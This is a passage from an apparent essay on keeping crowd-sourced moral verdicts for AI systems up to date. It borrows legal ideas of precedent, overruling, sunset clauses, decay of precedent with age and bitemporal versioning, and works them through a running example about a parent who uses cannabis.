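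Suppose the old cannabis case has two factors towards "wrong", *uses* (the parent uses cannabis) and *home* (the children are in the house), and one towards "acceptable", *asleep*. The precedent forces "wrong" for a parent who also smokes indoors, since that only adds a factor against her. If cannabis is legal in the parent's state, *legal* is a new factor in her favour, so the model lets her case be distinguished and the precedent doesn't force a verdict.

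Short records make precedents too easy to distinguish, because the model treats any fact that a case doesn't mention as absent. If a parent says that she keeps her cannabis in a locked cupboard, she adds a factor in her favour and the precedent no longer binds her, although the judges of 2019 may have assumed that the cannabis was locked away. A rule such as "You shouldn't smoke weed" mentions nothing in the smoker's favour, so a single mitigating fact is enough to avoid it. If the model were applied strictly, the broadest rules in Social Chemistry 101 would therefore bind hardly anyone.

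Precedents can also conflict. Di Florio and colleagues give an example with two trade secret cases. In both, the plaintiff had taken security measures, but others could work out the secret from the product. In the first case, the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, yet won. In the second, the plaintiff hadn't disclosed it and the defendant had obtained it by deception. This plaintiff had the stronger case but lost. A third case with the two shared facts plus both disclosure and deception would be at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, so the precedents would require both outcomes. Horty's model avoids this by assuming that past decisions are consistent, but real ones often aren't.

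### Rank, time and authority

*When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) resolves such conflicts by adding who decided each case and when. The table gives the main definitions, with some notation simplified. In it, *f*(*s*) is the verdict in case *s*, *c*(*s*) is the body that gave it, and *s* R *t* means that *s* is relevant to *t*. The test above is one possible test of relevance.

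| Notion | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | body *c* is above body *d* | *c* H *d* |
| Binding force | the verdicts of *c* bind *d* | *c* B *d* |
| Time | *s* came strictly before *t* | *s* < *t* |
| Precedent | *s* is earlier than *t* and relevant to it | *s* < *t* and *s* R *t* |
| Binding precedent | a precedent from a body whose verdicts bind the one deciding *t* | *s* < *t*, *s* R *t* and *c*(*s*) B *c*(*t*) |
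| Overruling power | *c* is above *d*, or *c* and *d* are the same body and its own verdicts don't bind it | *c* H *d*, or *c* = *d* and not *c* B *c* |
| Overruling | *t* gives the opposite verdict to its precedent *s*, and its body has the power to overrule the body behind *s* | *s* < *t*, *s* R *t*, *f*(*t*) ≠ *f*(*s*), and *c*(*t*) has overruling power over *c*(*s*) |

In common law systems such as England's, higher courts bind lower ones, and some courts also bind themselves. In the 2024 paper, a court that binds itself can overrule its own precedent if the new case contains a special marker, *l*, which stands for conditions such as the UK Supreme Court's larger panel. The 2025 paper drops the marker and assumes that a court can overrule itself only if its own decisions don't bind it. The table uses the 2025 version.

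Another definition covers decisions made in ignorance of binding authority, which lawyers call *per incuriam*. Roughly, case *t* is *per incuriam* if its verdict differs from that of a binding precedent *s* still in force (*f*(*s*) ≠ *f*(*t*)), and no binding precedent in force with the same verdict as *t* ranked at least as high as *s* and, if from the same court as *s*, was at least as recent. This test is applied to the verdicts alone, so the model can't distinguish a court that overlooked a precedent from one that defied it. A court may disregard its own *per incuriam* decisions, but a lower court must still follow those of a higher one.

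The model first excludes overruled cases and a court's own *per incuriam* decisions. It then applies the latest decision from the highest court that has ruled. If two conflicting decisions tie on both court rank and date, it returns both outcomes. Di Florio and colleagues allow ties because a court can't be expected to know about a decision from the same week.

Ties would be common in the datasets described earlier. The verdicts in Scruples have no individual dates, so two conflicting verdicts on similar stories would count as simultaneous, and the model could not resolve the conflict. Overruling by date requires a date for each verdict, and adding these dates is the easiest improvement a maintainer can make.

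### The cannabis verdict overruled

Suppose a repository has a team of annotators and a review panel above them. The annotators' verdicts bind the annotators themselves and the AI system, and the panel's verdicts bind everyone except the panel.

| Entry | Year | Decided by | Towards "wrong" | Towards "acceptable" | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *v*₁ | 2019 | annotators | *uses*, *home* | *asleep* | wrong |
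| *v*₂ | 2021 | annotators | *uses*, *home*, *smoke* | *asleep* | wrong |
| *v*₃ | 2026 | panel | *uses*, *home* | *asleep* | acceptable |
| *v*₄ | 2027 | annotators | *uses*, *home* | *asleep* | wrong |

The 2019 verdict determines the 2021 verdict, because the second parent does everything the first does and also smokes indoors. In 2026, the panel reconsiders the original facts and judges them acceptable. This verdict (*v*₃) overrules the 2019 verdict (*v*₁) because it is later, reaches the opposite conclusion on the same factors, and comes from a higher body. The annotators could not have overruled *v*₁, because their own verdicts bind them.

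In 2027, an annotator who hasn't heard about the panel's decision marks the same facts "wrong" (*v*₄). The only precedent that supports her verdict is *v*₁, which is no longer in force, so *v*₄ is *per incuriam*. When a parent with the same facts asks the AI system in 2028, *v*₃ and *v*₄ conflict, so the system follows *v*₃, which came from the higher body, and answers "acceptable".

A system that takes the majority verdict of its precedents, as Chen and Zhang's does, could easily fail to apply an overruling. If it treated all four entries as precedents, it would count three votes for "wrong" and one for "acceptable", and the panel's decision would have no effect until new verdicts outnumbered the old ones. A repository that allows overruling therefore has to remove overruled entries before it counts votes.

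But maintainers shouldn't delete those entries, because an overruling can fail. Suppose the panel answers to a national board, which had ruled in 2025 that the same conduct was wrong. The panel then had no authority to decide otherwise, so *v*₃ is *per incuriam*. In the 2025 version of the model, Di Florio and colleagues treat such an overruling as void and restore the old precedent. The 2024 version had no such rule, so the precedent would have stayed overruled.

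### Verdicts that relied on the old one

The panel's decision leaves *v*₂ in place. To overrule *v*₂, the panel's case would have to be at least as strong for "wrong" as the 2021 case, and it isn't, because nobody in the panel's case smokes indoors. The system will therefore still return "wrong" for a parent who smokes indoors. That verdict may be correct, since smoke can reach the children. But the annotators may have reached it in 2021 only because *v*₁ forced it, in which case nobody has judged whether the smoke matters.

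The definitions don't require a review of such verdicts, so the maintainers have to order one. They could list every later entry in which the overruled precedent forced the recorded verdict, then check whether another precedent still in force would give the same result. If none would, new judges should consider the case without seeing the old verdict, because other people's judgments can sway them. If the new judges reverse it, the maintainers repeat the search from that entry.

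A log of the precedents used in each decision would make the list much shorter. Chen and Zhang's procedure already shows these precedents for every decision. Without a log, the test above will also list verdicts that annotators reached independently, which don't need review just because *v*₁ has been overruled.

A panel can save some of this work by choosing its case carefully. If it considered the case of the parent who smokes indoors and still found her conduct acceptable, that decision would overrule both *v*₁ and *v*₂, because each would have required a verdict of "wrong" on those facts. In general, a decision overrules the most verdicts when it concerns the worst conduct the panel is prepared to accept. But the panel has to believe its own verdict, so if it thinks that smoking near sleeping children is wrong, it should overrule only *v*₁.

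*v*₄ is a problem here too, because it comes from a body above the AI system. The system has to keep following it in any case the panel's decision doesn't cover, including indoor smoking. In courts, this rule presumably stops lower judges from ignoring any decision they can call careless. The maintainers of a repository have no good reason to copy it, and should mark *v*₄ as void as soon as they notice the mistake.

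In most existing datasets, the verdicts don't depend on one another. The workers who wrote rules for Social Chemistry 101 judged their situations separately, and nobody told them to follow earlier verdicts. Overruling one entry about cannabis would leave hundreds of similar entries in place, because nothing formally connects them to it, and a retrieval program would return the next closest one. A court can overturn a line of cases by overruling the one they rest on, but the panel would have to decide which factors its ruling covers and apply the ruling to every entry that fits.

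### What a crowd verdict leaves out

Judges explain their decisions, and Caputo points out that the explanation gives later decision-makers more information when they use the case as a precedent. *Montgomery* was about childbirth, but lawyers knew the court had rejected the idea that doctors decide how much a patient should hear. A lawyer could therefore predict the decision's effect on a case about eye surgery.

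When the panel replaces "wrong" with "acceptable" in the parent's case, it could be rejecting any of several ideas, and the stored word "wrong" doesn't indicate which. People may have thought cannabis itself was bad, in which case a verdict against a babysitter who smokes on her evening off may also be out of date. They may have objected only to breaking the law, in which case verdicts about cannabis in Idaho, where it is still illegal, should stand. Or they may have expected a parent to be fully alert all night and since relaxed that standard, which would call into question verdicts about parents who drink or take sleeping pills.

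The legal criteria become hard to apply for the same reason, since a maintainer can't assess the quality of reasoning that nobody recorded. Workability is easier to assess, because she can ask several people to apply a verdict to new cases and see whether they agree. She can also check consistency, for instance by asking why the repository lists wine after bedtime as acceptable but not cannabis.

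Reliance matters less for most moral verdicts than in law. A company may have signed a twenty-year contract relying on a court decision, but few people will have made comparable plans because of a line in a dataset. The parent can change her evenings as soon as the advice changes. Reliance would be stronger where verdicts work as rules, as in the moderation of online communities, because a member who posted something the moderators had always allowed could fairly complain if they punished her for it. On the whole, weak reliance suggests that maintainers can overrule verdicts more readily than courts do.

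Two crowd workers who judge the same act will often disagree even though neither has overlooked anything. A conflict between two decisions of the same court, by contrast, is unusual and suggests that something went wrong. Di Florio and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, if the highest binding court has two conflicting decisions still in force and the decisions can't tie in time, one of them must be *per incuriam*. If the workers count as a court that binds itself, the model will classify many of the later verdicts as *per incuriam*. If they count as a court that isn't bound by its own decisions, the model will treat every later dissent as an overruling, and the repository's position will depend on who answered last.

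A single worker is more like an English county court, whose decisions set no binding precedent. So overruling a stored verdict should require a deliberate decision by an authorised body that has looked at enough judgments to tell a change in opinion from noise. The UK Supreme Court uses larger panels for a similar purpose, although seven or nine judges would be far too few to measure opinion.

### Recording reasons

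Asking annotators for their reasons would partly fix this. Suppose ten people judge the parent in 2019 and seven say "wrong". Four of the seven object only because cannabis is illegal, two because they think it harms health, and one because of the example it sets. If the state then legalises cannabis, a maintainer can predict that the four will probably drop their objection, leaving three out of ten who say "wrong". The majority verdict would change to "acceptable" although nobody's principles had changed. She could ask those four again, or new annotators who give the same reason, before paying for a full round of judgments. She could also search the repository for other verdicts that depend on something being illegal.

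In the example, most of the ten called the conduct wrong, but no single reason had majority support. Judges sometimes split this way too, and lawyers then argue about what rule the decision set. Such splits would probably be routine with crowds, so a maintainer should store the count for each reason and not pick one as the official explanation.

People's stated reasons may also fail to explain their verdicts. Doctors in 1961 and 1979 cited clinical experience for opposite policies, so a maintainer who rejected that reason would not know which other verdicts to review. It would probably help to ask people a narrower question, such as which change in the facts would have altered their verdict. The legal experts in Feng and colleagues' workshops answered a similar question when they discussed which details their choices depended on. If someone answers "I'd accept it if it were legal", a maintainer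 knows to watch for a change in the law. She can check the answer by showing the same person a version of the case in which the drug is legal.

People can disagree about how far an overruling reaches even when the reasons for it are well recorded. In *Lawrence*, Justice Kennedy explained at length why *Bowers* was wrong, but federal appeals courts still disagreed about what followed. In 2007, one upheld, for the second time, Alabama's ban on selling sex toys, holding that public morality was still a good enough reason for a law. The next year, another struck down a similar ban in Texas because of *Lawrence*. The maintainers of a repository should expect similar disputes about verdicts related to an overruled one, and will need people to settle them.

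The reasons behind the verdicts in existing large datasets are mostly lost. Some survive in the original Reddit comments, which Scruples reduced to votes. It would be safer for developers to mark a missing reason as unknown, and have new judges explain themselves when they next consider the case, than to ask a language model to write a plausible reason for every old verdict. Those reasons would be guesses about what the workers had in mind, and a panel that overruled a verdict might be rejecting an argument that none of the workers had made.

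## Expiry dates and declining weight

A panel can overrule a verdict only after someone notices that it is out of date, and in a collection of hundreds of thousands of entries, most will never be checked. A maintainer can instead give each verdict an expiry date, on which it lapses unless somebody renews it, or reduce its weight each year. Neither method requires anyone to challenge the verdict, but they can also remove or weaken verdicts that are still good.

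### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation has no right to bind the next. He calculated the 19-year term from a French table of ages at death. In an imagined society with 23,994 births a year, 348,417 people would be over 21 at any time, and half of them would die within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. By then, most of the people who could have consented to a law are dead.

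How fast people die is a poor guide to how fast opinion changes. Under a 19-year rule, a 2001 verdict that same-sex relations are wrong would have lasted until 2020, although Gallup found Americans about evenly split by 2009. A 2001 verdict against affairs would also have lapsed in 2020, even though opinion had not changed. Jefferson's number is therefore a bad one to copy for verdicts that are supposed to match current opinion. His own argument is unaffected, because it is about who has the right to make laws, and under it even a popular law expires.

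Jefferson gave a more useful argument when he answered the objection that a law needn't expire if the living can always repeal it. He replied that factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way of repeal, so a law of limited duration is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". In a repository, a parent who gets an outdated answer about cannabis probably doesn't know that a stored verdict produced it. To change the verdict, she would have to find the entry and persuade a panel to reconsider it. An expiry date moves that work to whoever wants to keep the verdict.

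In his reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison pointed out that the obstacles to repealing a bad law also make it hard to renew a good one. If property laws lapsed, owners would lose their rights, and people would fight over what the new laws should be. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached. He preferred to infer that people consent to existing laws if they don't object.

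That inference is weak for stored verdicts, because hardly anyone has seen them. His worry about gaps is a stronger objection. If the cannabis verdict lapses without a replacement, the next parent who asks will still expect an answer. A retrieval program will return the next closest entry, which might be the one about the parent who smokes indoors or the bare rule "You shouldn't smoke weed". If nothing close remains, a language model will answer from its training, which may contain the same old attitude. The parent could easily get a worse answer than the lapsed verdict.

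### Renewal in practice

According to Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision*, 35 American states passed general sunset laws in the 1970s and 1980s, starting with Colorado in 1976. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes the procedure in Texas. A state agency first evaluates itself, and then a special commission's staff analyse its performance, its costs and whether the state needs it. The commission holds public hearings and recommends keeping, reforming or abolishing the agency, which closes if lawmakers do nothing.

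States have closed few agencies under sunset laws, as Ballotpedia notes, and some have repealed the laws. The low closure rate could mean that most of the agencies deserved to continue, or that legislators approved them without examining them. There doesn't seem to be a national count that separates the two. The evidence from Idaho is more direct, though it comes through an advocacy group, the Idaho Freedom Foundation. The group quotes Jason Schwartz, legal director of the Institute for Policy Integrity, who found that the state's rules were "more or less automatically extended under sunset review".

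*The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a study by the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, concludes that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. It found the most consistent gains from sunset dates for whole agencies, though the gains varied widely between states.

Automatic renewal would do more harm in a repository than having no expiry date, because it puts a recent date on a judgment that nobody has reconsidered recently. Maintainers could test for it by adding some entries with deliberately reversed verdicts, such as "acceptable" for stealing from a friend. If the reviewers renew those too, they aren't reading the cases.

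A heavy workload makes automatic renewal more tempting. Workers wrote the 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry 101 within about seven months, so with a ten-year term, all of them would also lapse within about seven months. Spreading the terms evenly between five and fifteen years would reduce this to about 29,000 a year. In Australia, where many government regulations lapse after ten years, the Attorney-General must give Parliament a list of those due to lapse, up to 18 months ahead, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*. A maintainer with a similar list could start looking for new judges before the old verdicts expire.

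### Laws that fall out of use

In some legal systems a law can also lose its force because nobody uses it, which lawyers call desuetude. English courts will apply a neglected statute until Parliament repeals it. West Virginia's highest court accepts desuetude for criminal laws, and set three conditions for it in *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz* (1992). The act must be wrong only because the law forbids it, people must have broken the law openly and widely for a long time, and the authorities must have conspicuously declined to enforce it.

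These conditions would prevent a repository from treating a verdict as stale just because it is rarely used. A verdict on torture may go unused for years because few people ask a chatbot whether they may torture someone, just as a law that everybody obeys produces no prosecutions. The cannabis verdict is different if the program keeps retrieving it and people keep refusing to follow it. If eight out of ten people mark it "not applicable" when a parent's facts closely match the stored case, the maintainer has good evidence that the verdict has lost support, without paying for a survey. She would still need to check whether they had noticed a real difference between the cases.

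Guido Calabresi, a law professor who later became a federal judge, proposed a more active remedy in *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982). Legislatures pass many statutes and seldom return to them, so a law can survive long after it has lost majority support. He thought courts should be able to revise or discard an old statute that no longer fits the surrounding law, as they can with their own precedents. A legislature that still wanted the statute could pass it again.

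A review panel could treat verdicts the same way. Suppose its recent verdicts accept a parent who drinks wine after bedtime and a parent who takes a sleeping pill, while the old verdict on cannabis still says "wrong". The panel could suspend the old verdict because it fits badly with the newer ones, and restore it if new judges confirm it. An old verdict that fits well would stay in force, which is an advantage over a sunset date. But someone has to compare the verdicts, and the comparison may miss the problem if a whole collection has aged together, because its verdicts may still fit each other.

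### How fast courts stop citing precedents

Court decisions have no set expiry date, but judges cite them less as they age. *Legal Precedent* (Landes and Posner, 1976) tre
s precedents as a stock of capital that loses value as circumstances change. A ruling about a collision between two horse-drawn wagons, for example, is less useful once people drive cars. Landes and Posner recorded the age of every precedent cited in 658 federal appeals court decisions from 1974 and 1975. Half the citations to Supreme Court decisions were to ones less than 9.8 years old, and for other courts the figure was 4.3 years.

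Courts also produce more decisions than they used to, which by itself makes the typical citation recent. To correct for this, Landes and Posner divided the citations to each past year by the number of opinions written in that year, and fitted

ln(*C* / *I*) = *a* − *δt*,

where *C* is the number of citations to decisions *t* years old, *I* is the number of opinions from that year, *a* is a constant and *δ* is the rate at which precedents lose value. They mostly found rates of 2% to 7% a year. A precedent that loses value at a constant rate *δ* has a half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value, of 0.693/*δ*. The range therefore corresponds to half-lives of about 35 to 10 years.

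Some rates fell far outside this range. Civil rights precedents from courts other than the Supreme Court lost about 33% a year, a half-life of two years. That estimate comes from only 43 cases, in a field where Congress was passing new laws. Supreme Court precedents on civil rights lost less than 4% a year in the same sample. Landes and Posner expected broad principles to outlast narrow rulings, and thought the Supreme Court chose cases that would produce broad principles. This suggests that two verdicts on the same subject could need very different expiry dates.

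In *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, Black and Spriggs (2013) tracked how often courts cited Supreme Court decisions from 1946 to 2004 as the decisions aged. Between a decision's first and twentieth years, citations to it fell by about 81% in the Supreme Court and 85% in the appeals courts, with most of the decline coming early. The table gives their figures for two ten-year periods and the half-life each would imply.

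| Court citing the precedent | Fall in the first ten years | Implied half-life | Fall in ten years from age 40 | Implied half-life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supreme Court | 65% | 6.6 years | 11% | about 60 years |
| Appeals courts | 72% | 5.4 years | 30% | about 19 years |

No single half-life fits both periods. One likely reason is that some precedents last longer than others. Judges stop citing the short-lived ones early, so the ones they still cite after forty years are mostly durable. This may also explain part of the gap between the two studies, because Landes and Posner fitted one constant rate to about a century of citations, which averages the fast early losses with the slow later ones.

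It is hard for a maintainer to tell from the start which precedents will last. Black and Spriggs tested many possible predictors and found that few made any appreciable difference. The most useful were measures of how courts had already cited the case, but even their effects were modest and faded. In a review on the website Jotwell, Lee Epstein points out that precedents interpreting statutes lost value at nearly the same pace as those interpreting the Constitution, despite good reasons to expect a difference.

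These figures measure how often judges use a precedent, not whether they still agree with it. A judge may cite a 2010 decision that restates a rule from 1980, so the older case is cited less even though its rule still applies. Landes and Posner also mention that a precedent can be so clear that it prevents disputes and is never cited, though they think this is rare. Stored moral verdicts aren't restated in this way unless somebody pays for new judgments. A maintainer who reduced their weight at the rate precedents lose citations would therefore discount verdicts that still hold, without newer ones to replace them.

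### Weighting verdicts by age

The simplest way to make verdicts count for less as they age is to give each one the weight

weight = 2^(−age / half-life).

A new verdict weighs 1, a verdict one half-life old weighs 0.5, and a verdict two half-lives old weighs 0.25. When the program compares precedents, it adds up the weights on each side instead of counting votes. A developer can also use the weights in training. In the earlier example with records from 2005 and 2025, a half-life of seven years would make each 2005 record weigh 0.14 times as much as a 2025 record. The chance of "wrong" would fall from 70% to about 52%, closer to the 40% of judges who said "wrong" in 2025.

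With the same half-life, old verdicts can still outweigh a small number of new ones. Suppose a repository has three verdicts of "wrong" on the cannabis case, all seven years old, and one new verdict of "acceptable". The old verdicts weigh 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the new one weighs 1, so the answer is still "wrong".

Every weight halves at the same pace, so whichever side is ahead stays ahead until someone adds another verdict. Seven years later, the three old verdicts weigh 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and the newer one weighs 0.5. To outweigh three older verdicts, a single verdict has to be more than 7 × log₂ 3 years (about 11 years) younger than they are. If all the verdicts come from the same few months, as in Social Chemistry 101, their weights stay almost equal and the formula makes almost no difference.

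With a half-life below about 4.4 years, the one new verdict would have outweighed the three older ones. But one person would then have overruled three, and their disagreement might not reflect a change over time, since two people often disagree about a case on the same day.

More seriously, the formula treats every subject alike. Suppose a repository has ten verdicts, all 28 years old, that torturing a prisoner is wrong. With a half-life of seven years, each weighs 1/16, and together they weigh 0.625. A single new verdict of "acceptable" from a careless or malicious worker outweighs all ten. The formula discounts ten equally old verdicts on running a blender at 5am by the same amount, although manners seem far more likely to have changed. If the system also ignores verdicts below some minimum weight, it will eventually have no precedent against torture.

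### Deleting cases without losing answers

Computer scientists have a different reason for removing old cases. In case-based reasoning, a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution of a similar stored one. Each stored case makes the program's search longer, so developers want to delete some of them. Managing such a collection is called case-base maintenance. In *Remembering To Forget*, Smyth and Keane (1995) proposed choosing which cases to delete by considering which problems the program could no longer solve without them.

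They define the coverage of a case as the set of problems it can solve. Since nobody can list every future problem, they use the stored cases themselves as a sample. This gives four kinds of case:

- An auxiliary case covers only problems that another single case also covers, along with others, so deleting it costs nothing.
- Support cases come in groups with the same coverage, so one of each group is enough.
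- A spanning case links areas that other cases already cover, and matters only if those cases disappear.
- A pivotal case is one that no other case can solve, so the program loses an ability when it goes.

The program deletes cases in that order, beginning with the auxiliary ones. Smyth and Keane tested this on a system that valued houses. It started with 50 cases, could keep up to 75, and had 160 problems to solve. With their method, the system could still solve all of them at the end. Its ability fell to 86% of the original level when it deleted cases at random, and to 80% when it deleted the cases that saved the least time.

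For moral verdicts, we can say that one stored case covers another if the first forces the same verdict in the second under the test from Horty's model. The original cannabis case then covers the case of the parent who smokes indoors, but not the reverse. If those are the only two cannabis cases in the repository, the indoor case is auxiliary and the original is pivotal. The program would therefore delete the indoor case first and keep the original, with its stale verdict, for as long as possible.

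Smyth and Keane call a system competent if it can produce an answer. Their experiment included no cases whose answers had gone out of date, and their method is most likely to protect a stale verdict when it is the only one on its subject. The method also treats repeated judgments of the same case as unnecessary. If a hundred people have judged the parent, it needs only one of their judgments, but a maintainer needs all hundred to see how opinion divides.

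The categories are still useful for deciding which verdicts to renew first. Pivotal verdicts should have replacements ready, but auxiliary ones can lapse without leaving a gap. *Remembering to Add* presents a later method for choosing which cases to add rather than which to delete. It may suit a maintainer who can collect only a few thousand new judgments and wants them to cover as many questions as possible.

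### Setting dates by measured change

A better reply to the torture problem is to let each verdict's term depend on how fast opinion on its subject moves. A maintainer could start from

term = distance from an even split / speed of change,

with the distance in percentage points and the speed in points a year. If 60% of people call the parent's conduct wrong and the figure is falling by two points a year, the majority would disappear in five years, so the verdict should come up for renewal before then. Acceptance of affairs was 43 points short of an even split in 2001 and has barely moved since. The formula would give that verdict centuries, so the maintainer would need to set a maximum, perhaps fifteen years, in case something unexpected happens.

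The formula would not have predicted the sudden fall in acceptance of birth control, but the verdict "acceptable" still matched the majority because acceptance remained at 83%. The verdicts most at risk are those close to an even split, where a small shift in opinion can reverse the answer.

Calculating speed requires at least two measurements. Oken's 1961 survey of doctors, for example, would have given a maintainer a large distance but no speed, and so no basis for setting a long term before expiry. A subject measured only once should therefore start with a short term, which the maintainer can lengthen if a second measurement matches the first.

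Measuring one case reliably can take hundreds of judges at each date. Black and Spriggs's results suggest that a case's obvious features can't replace this measurement, because such features hardly predicted how fast a precedent would lose influence. A maintainer could reduce the work by measuring how fast verdicts change on a few cases in each subject and applying that rate to the rest. This works only if verdicts on the same subject change at similar rates. Views on whether cannabis should be legal, for example, might change much faster than views on parents who use it.

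Expiry terms based on measured change would usually be longer for a verdict on torture than for a rule of etiquette, but not always. If surveys found the public evenly split over torturing terrorism suspects, the formula would make the verdict on that case expire almost at once. Someone who wanted to keep the verdict could exempt it, as Australia exempts some regulations from its ten-year limit, but would need a reason other than public opinion. West Virginia's court made a similar exception when it limited desuetude, the lapse of laws through long disuse, to laws against acts that are wrong only because a law forbids them.

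Even a well-chosen expiry date leaves a gap if the new judgments arrive late. The maintainer must then either keep the old verdict or leave the question without one. For the parent with the cannabis, the system should probably say that people judged her conduct wrong in 2019 and that nobody has checked since. For torture, the old verdict should stay in force until its replacement is ready, because a mistaken "acceptable" could do far more harm than a verdict a few years past its date.

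## Keeping dated versions of verdicts

When a panel overrules the cannabis verdict or the verdict expires, somebody has to change the file. The quickest way is to type "acceptable" over "wrong". The next parent then gets a current answer, but nobody can see the earlier verdict.

The loss matters when someone asks about an old answer. Suppose a developer trains a model on the collection in 2025, and in 2026 the maintainer overwrites an entry's verdict of "wrong" with "acceptable". A parent then complains that the model called her conduct wrong. An investigator opens the file, finds "acceptable", and concludes that the model failed to learn its training data. The investigator could spend weeks looking for a fault in a model that had correctly learned the original verdict.

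Overwriting a verdict also makes a bad revision hard to undo. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company rolled back an update to o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. OpenAI could do this because it still had the earlier version. A maintainer who learns that a new verdict came from careless judges can likewise restore the old one only if it was kept.

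The simplest form of versioning is to save a complete copy of the collection at every release and never edit that copy. The copies show what the collection contained at each release, but not when public opinion changed, which may have been years before anyone updated the file.

### Two dates for each verdict

A bitemporal database stores two dates with each fact, one for when it was true in the world and one for when it was recorded. For a moral verdict, the first date is when the population began to hold the judgment, and the second is when it was added to the collection. Maintainers correct verdicts by adding new entries and leaving the old ones unchanged.

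The cannabis case might have three entries.

| Entry | Verdict | Held in the population from | Recorded in | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | wrong | 2019 | 2020 | the original annotators |
| 2 | acceptable | 2026 | 2026 | a new round of judgments |
| 3 | acceptable | 2023 | 2028 | a survey from 2023 that a university published five years late |

To look up a verdict, a user supplies two dates. The program ignores entries whose verdict began to hold after the first date and entries recorded after the second. It returns the most recently recorded entry among the rest.

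Suppose the user wants to know what people thought in 2024. The collection as it stood in 2024 gives "wrong", because only entry 1 qualifies. The collection as it stood in 2028 gives "acceptable", because entry 3 also qualifies and is later than entry 1.

The first answer is what a system that followed the collection would have told a parent in 2024. The second uses later evidence to give the best estimate of what her neighbours thought at the time. If she complains in 2028, an investigator can run both queries and see that the system followed the collection but the collection was out of date. If the first query had returned "acceptable", he would look for the fault in the model or the search program.

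The dates also show that the collection was at least three years behind, since most people already accepted the parent's conduct in 2023 and the collection didn't record a change until 2026. A maintainer who finds similar delays across many entries about drugs should probably shorten the expiry terms on that subject.

The database can add the recording date automatically, but the date on which a judgment began to hold is usually a guess. If surveys in 2019 and 2023 found different majorities, the majority view changed at some point between them, and storing that interval is more accurate than storing a single year. An entry about a limited period in the past also needs an end date, or the search rule will let it override everything after that period.

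Even with a complete history of the collection, an investigator can't explain an answer without a record of which version the system used. A retrieval program can log the entries it retrieved for each answer. For a trained model, the developer can record the date of the collection used in training. An investigator can then look up which verdicts the model was trained on, but not which of them produced the answer.

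A model's name is a poor substitute for such a log. OpenAI's release notes list a new default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 and a change to its response style in February, both under the same name. When the company removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT that March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, so a user who returned to one and repeated her question would have been asking a different model.

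### Ending a verdict or annulling it

Lawmakers can change the law retroactively, so a formal model of law also needs two time lines. *Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2008) represents a legal system as a series of dated versions, each with its own time line of when its rules apply.

They illustrate this with an invented tax law. From 1 January, people whose taxable income for the previous year exceeds $100,000 face a top rate of 50%, computed on 28 February. On 15 February, lawmakers cut the rate to 30%. The top rate for 28 February is therefore 50% for someone who files on 20 January but 30% for someone who files after 15 February, although both are asking about the same rate on the same day. In the cannabis example, the answer for 2024 likewise depended on the edition the investigator consulted.

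The distinction between abrogation and annulment depends on these time lines. Abrogation normally ends a rule from that point on and leaves its past effects in place. Annulment treats the rule as if it had never been valid and cancels all its effects, including past ones. Lawyers call the first *ex nunc* ("from now") and the second *ex tunc* ("from then").

Suppose a rule in force in 2006 counts anyone with an income below 5,000 euros as needy, and another rule lets needy people live in council housing for free. If lawmakers annul the first rule in 2007, a tenant with an income of 4,000 euros loses both her status and her right to the house. Governatori and Rotolo explain that if lawmakers abrogate the rule instead, lawyers may argue that she keeps the house. But her old status shouldn't qualify her for medical aid under a new 2007 law, because by then only people with incomes below 3,000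 euros count as needy. Abrogation can therefore preserve some past effects and block others, and the line between annulment and abrogation isn't always clear.

In the formal version, abrogation replaces the rule with a "void" rule, which stays in the system but can't produce anything new. Conclusions that people have already drawn from the old rule can carry over into later versions. Annulment replaces the rule with an "empty" one, which amounts to removing it, and adds further rules that cancel whatever depended on it. Governatori and Rotolo's example has three facts, *a*, *c* and *f*, and four rules:

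- *a* ⇒ *b*
- *b* and *c* ⇒ *d*
- *d* ⇒ *e*
- *f* ⇒ *e*

The conclusions *b*, *d* and *e* follow from the facts. If lawmakers abrogate the first rule, all three can remain in the next version. If they annul it, *b* and *d* are removed, but *e* remains because *f* supports it independently.

In a repository, *b* could be the verdict "wrong" on the original parent, and *d* the verdict on the parent who smokes indoors, which the annotators reached by relying on *b*. A third verdict, *e*, could be against a babysitter who smokes indoors, and follow both from *d* and from *f*, a separate finding about smoke and infants. Annulling *b* would cancel *d* but leave *e* in place, because *f* still supports it. The logic automates updates that maintainers would otherwise have to make by hand after an overruling, but it works only if the records show which verdicts depend on which.

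Governatori and Rotolo first tried to do without dates by deleting a conclusion along with everything that follows from it. This deleted too much. If *A* supports *B*, *B* supports *C*, and *A* also supports *C* directly, removing *B* and its consequences also removes *C*. A maintainer who used this method would delete the good verdict on the babysitter. Rotolo later showed in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (2010) that, under some restrictions, such methods can still capture significant aspects of both devices.

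If "wrong" accurately reported opinion in 2019 and opinion changed later, the maintainer should abrogate the verdict. The three entries in the table do this, and a query about 2019 still returns "wrong". A parenting forum that removed a member's post in 2020 because of the verdict applied the standard of the time and has no obvious reason to restore the post.

Now suppose the worker in 2019 clicked the wrong button, or misread the story and thought the parent was driving the children home. Most people would have called the parent's conduct acceptable even then, so the maintainer should annul the verdict. The maintainer adds an entry, recorded in 2028, with the verdict "acceptable" from 2019, and marks entry 1 as annulled. The forum now has a good reason to restore the post.

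A repository should still keep a verdict on record after annulling it. Anyone who asks what the collection contained in 2020 should get the verdict "wrong", because models learned it and may be repeating it. Similarly, in Governatori and Rotolo's model, a retroactive change alters how the current version treats an earlier period but leaves the earlier versions as they were.

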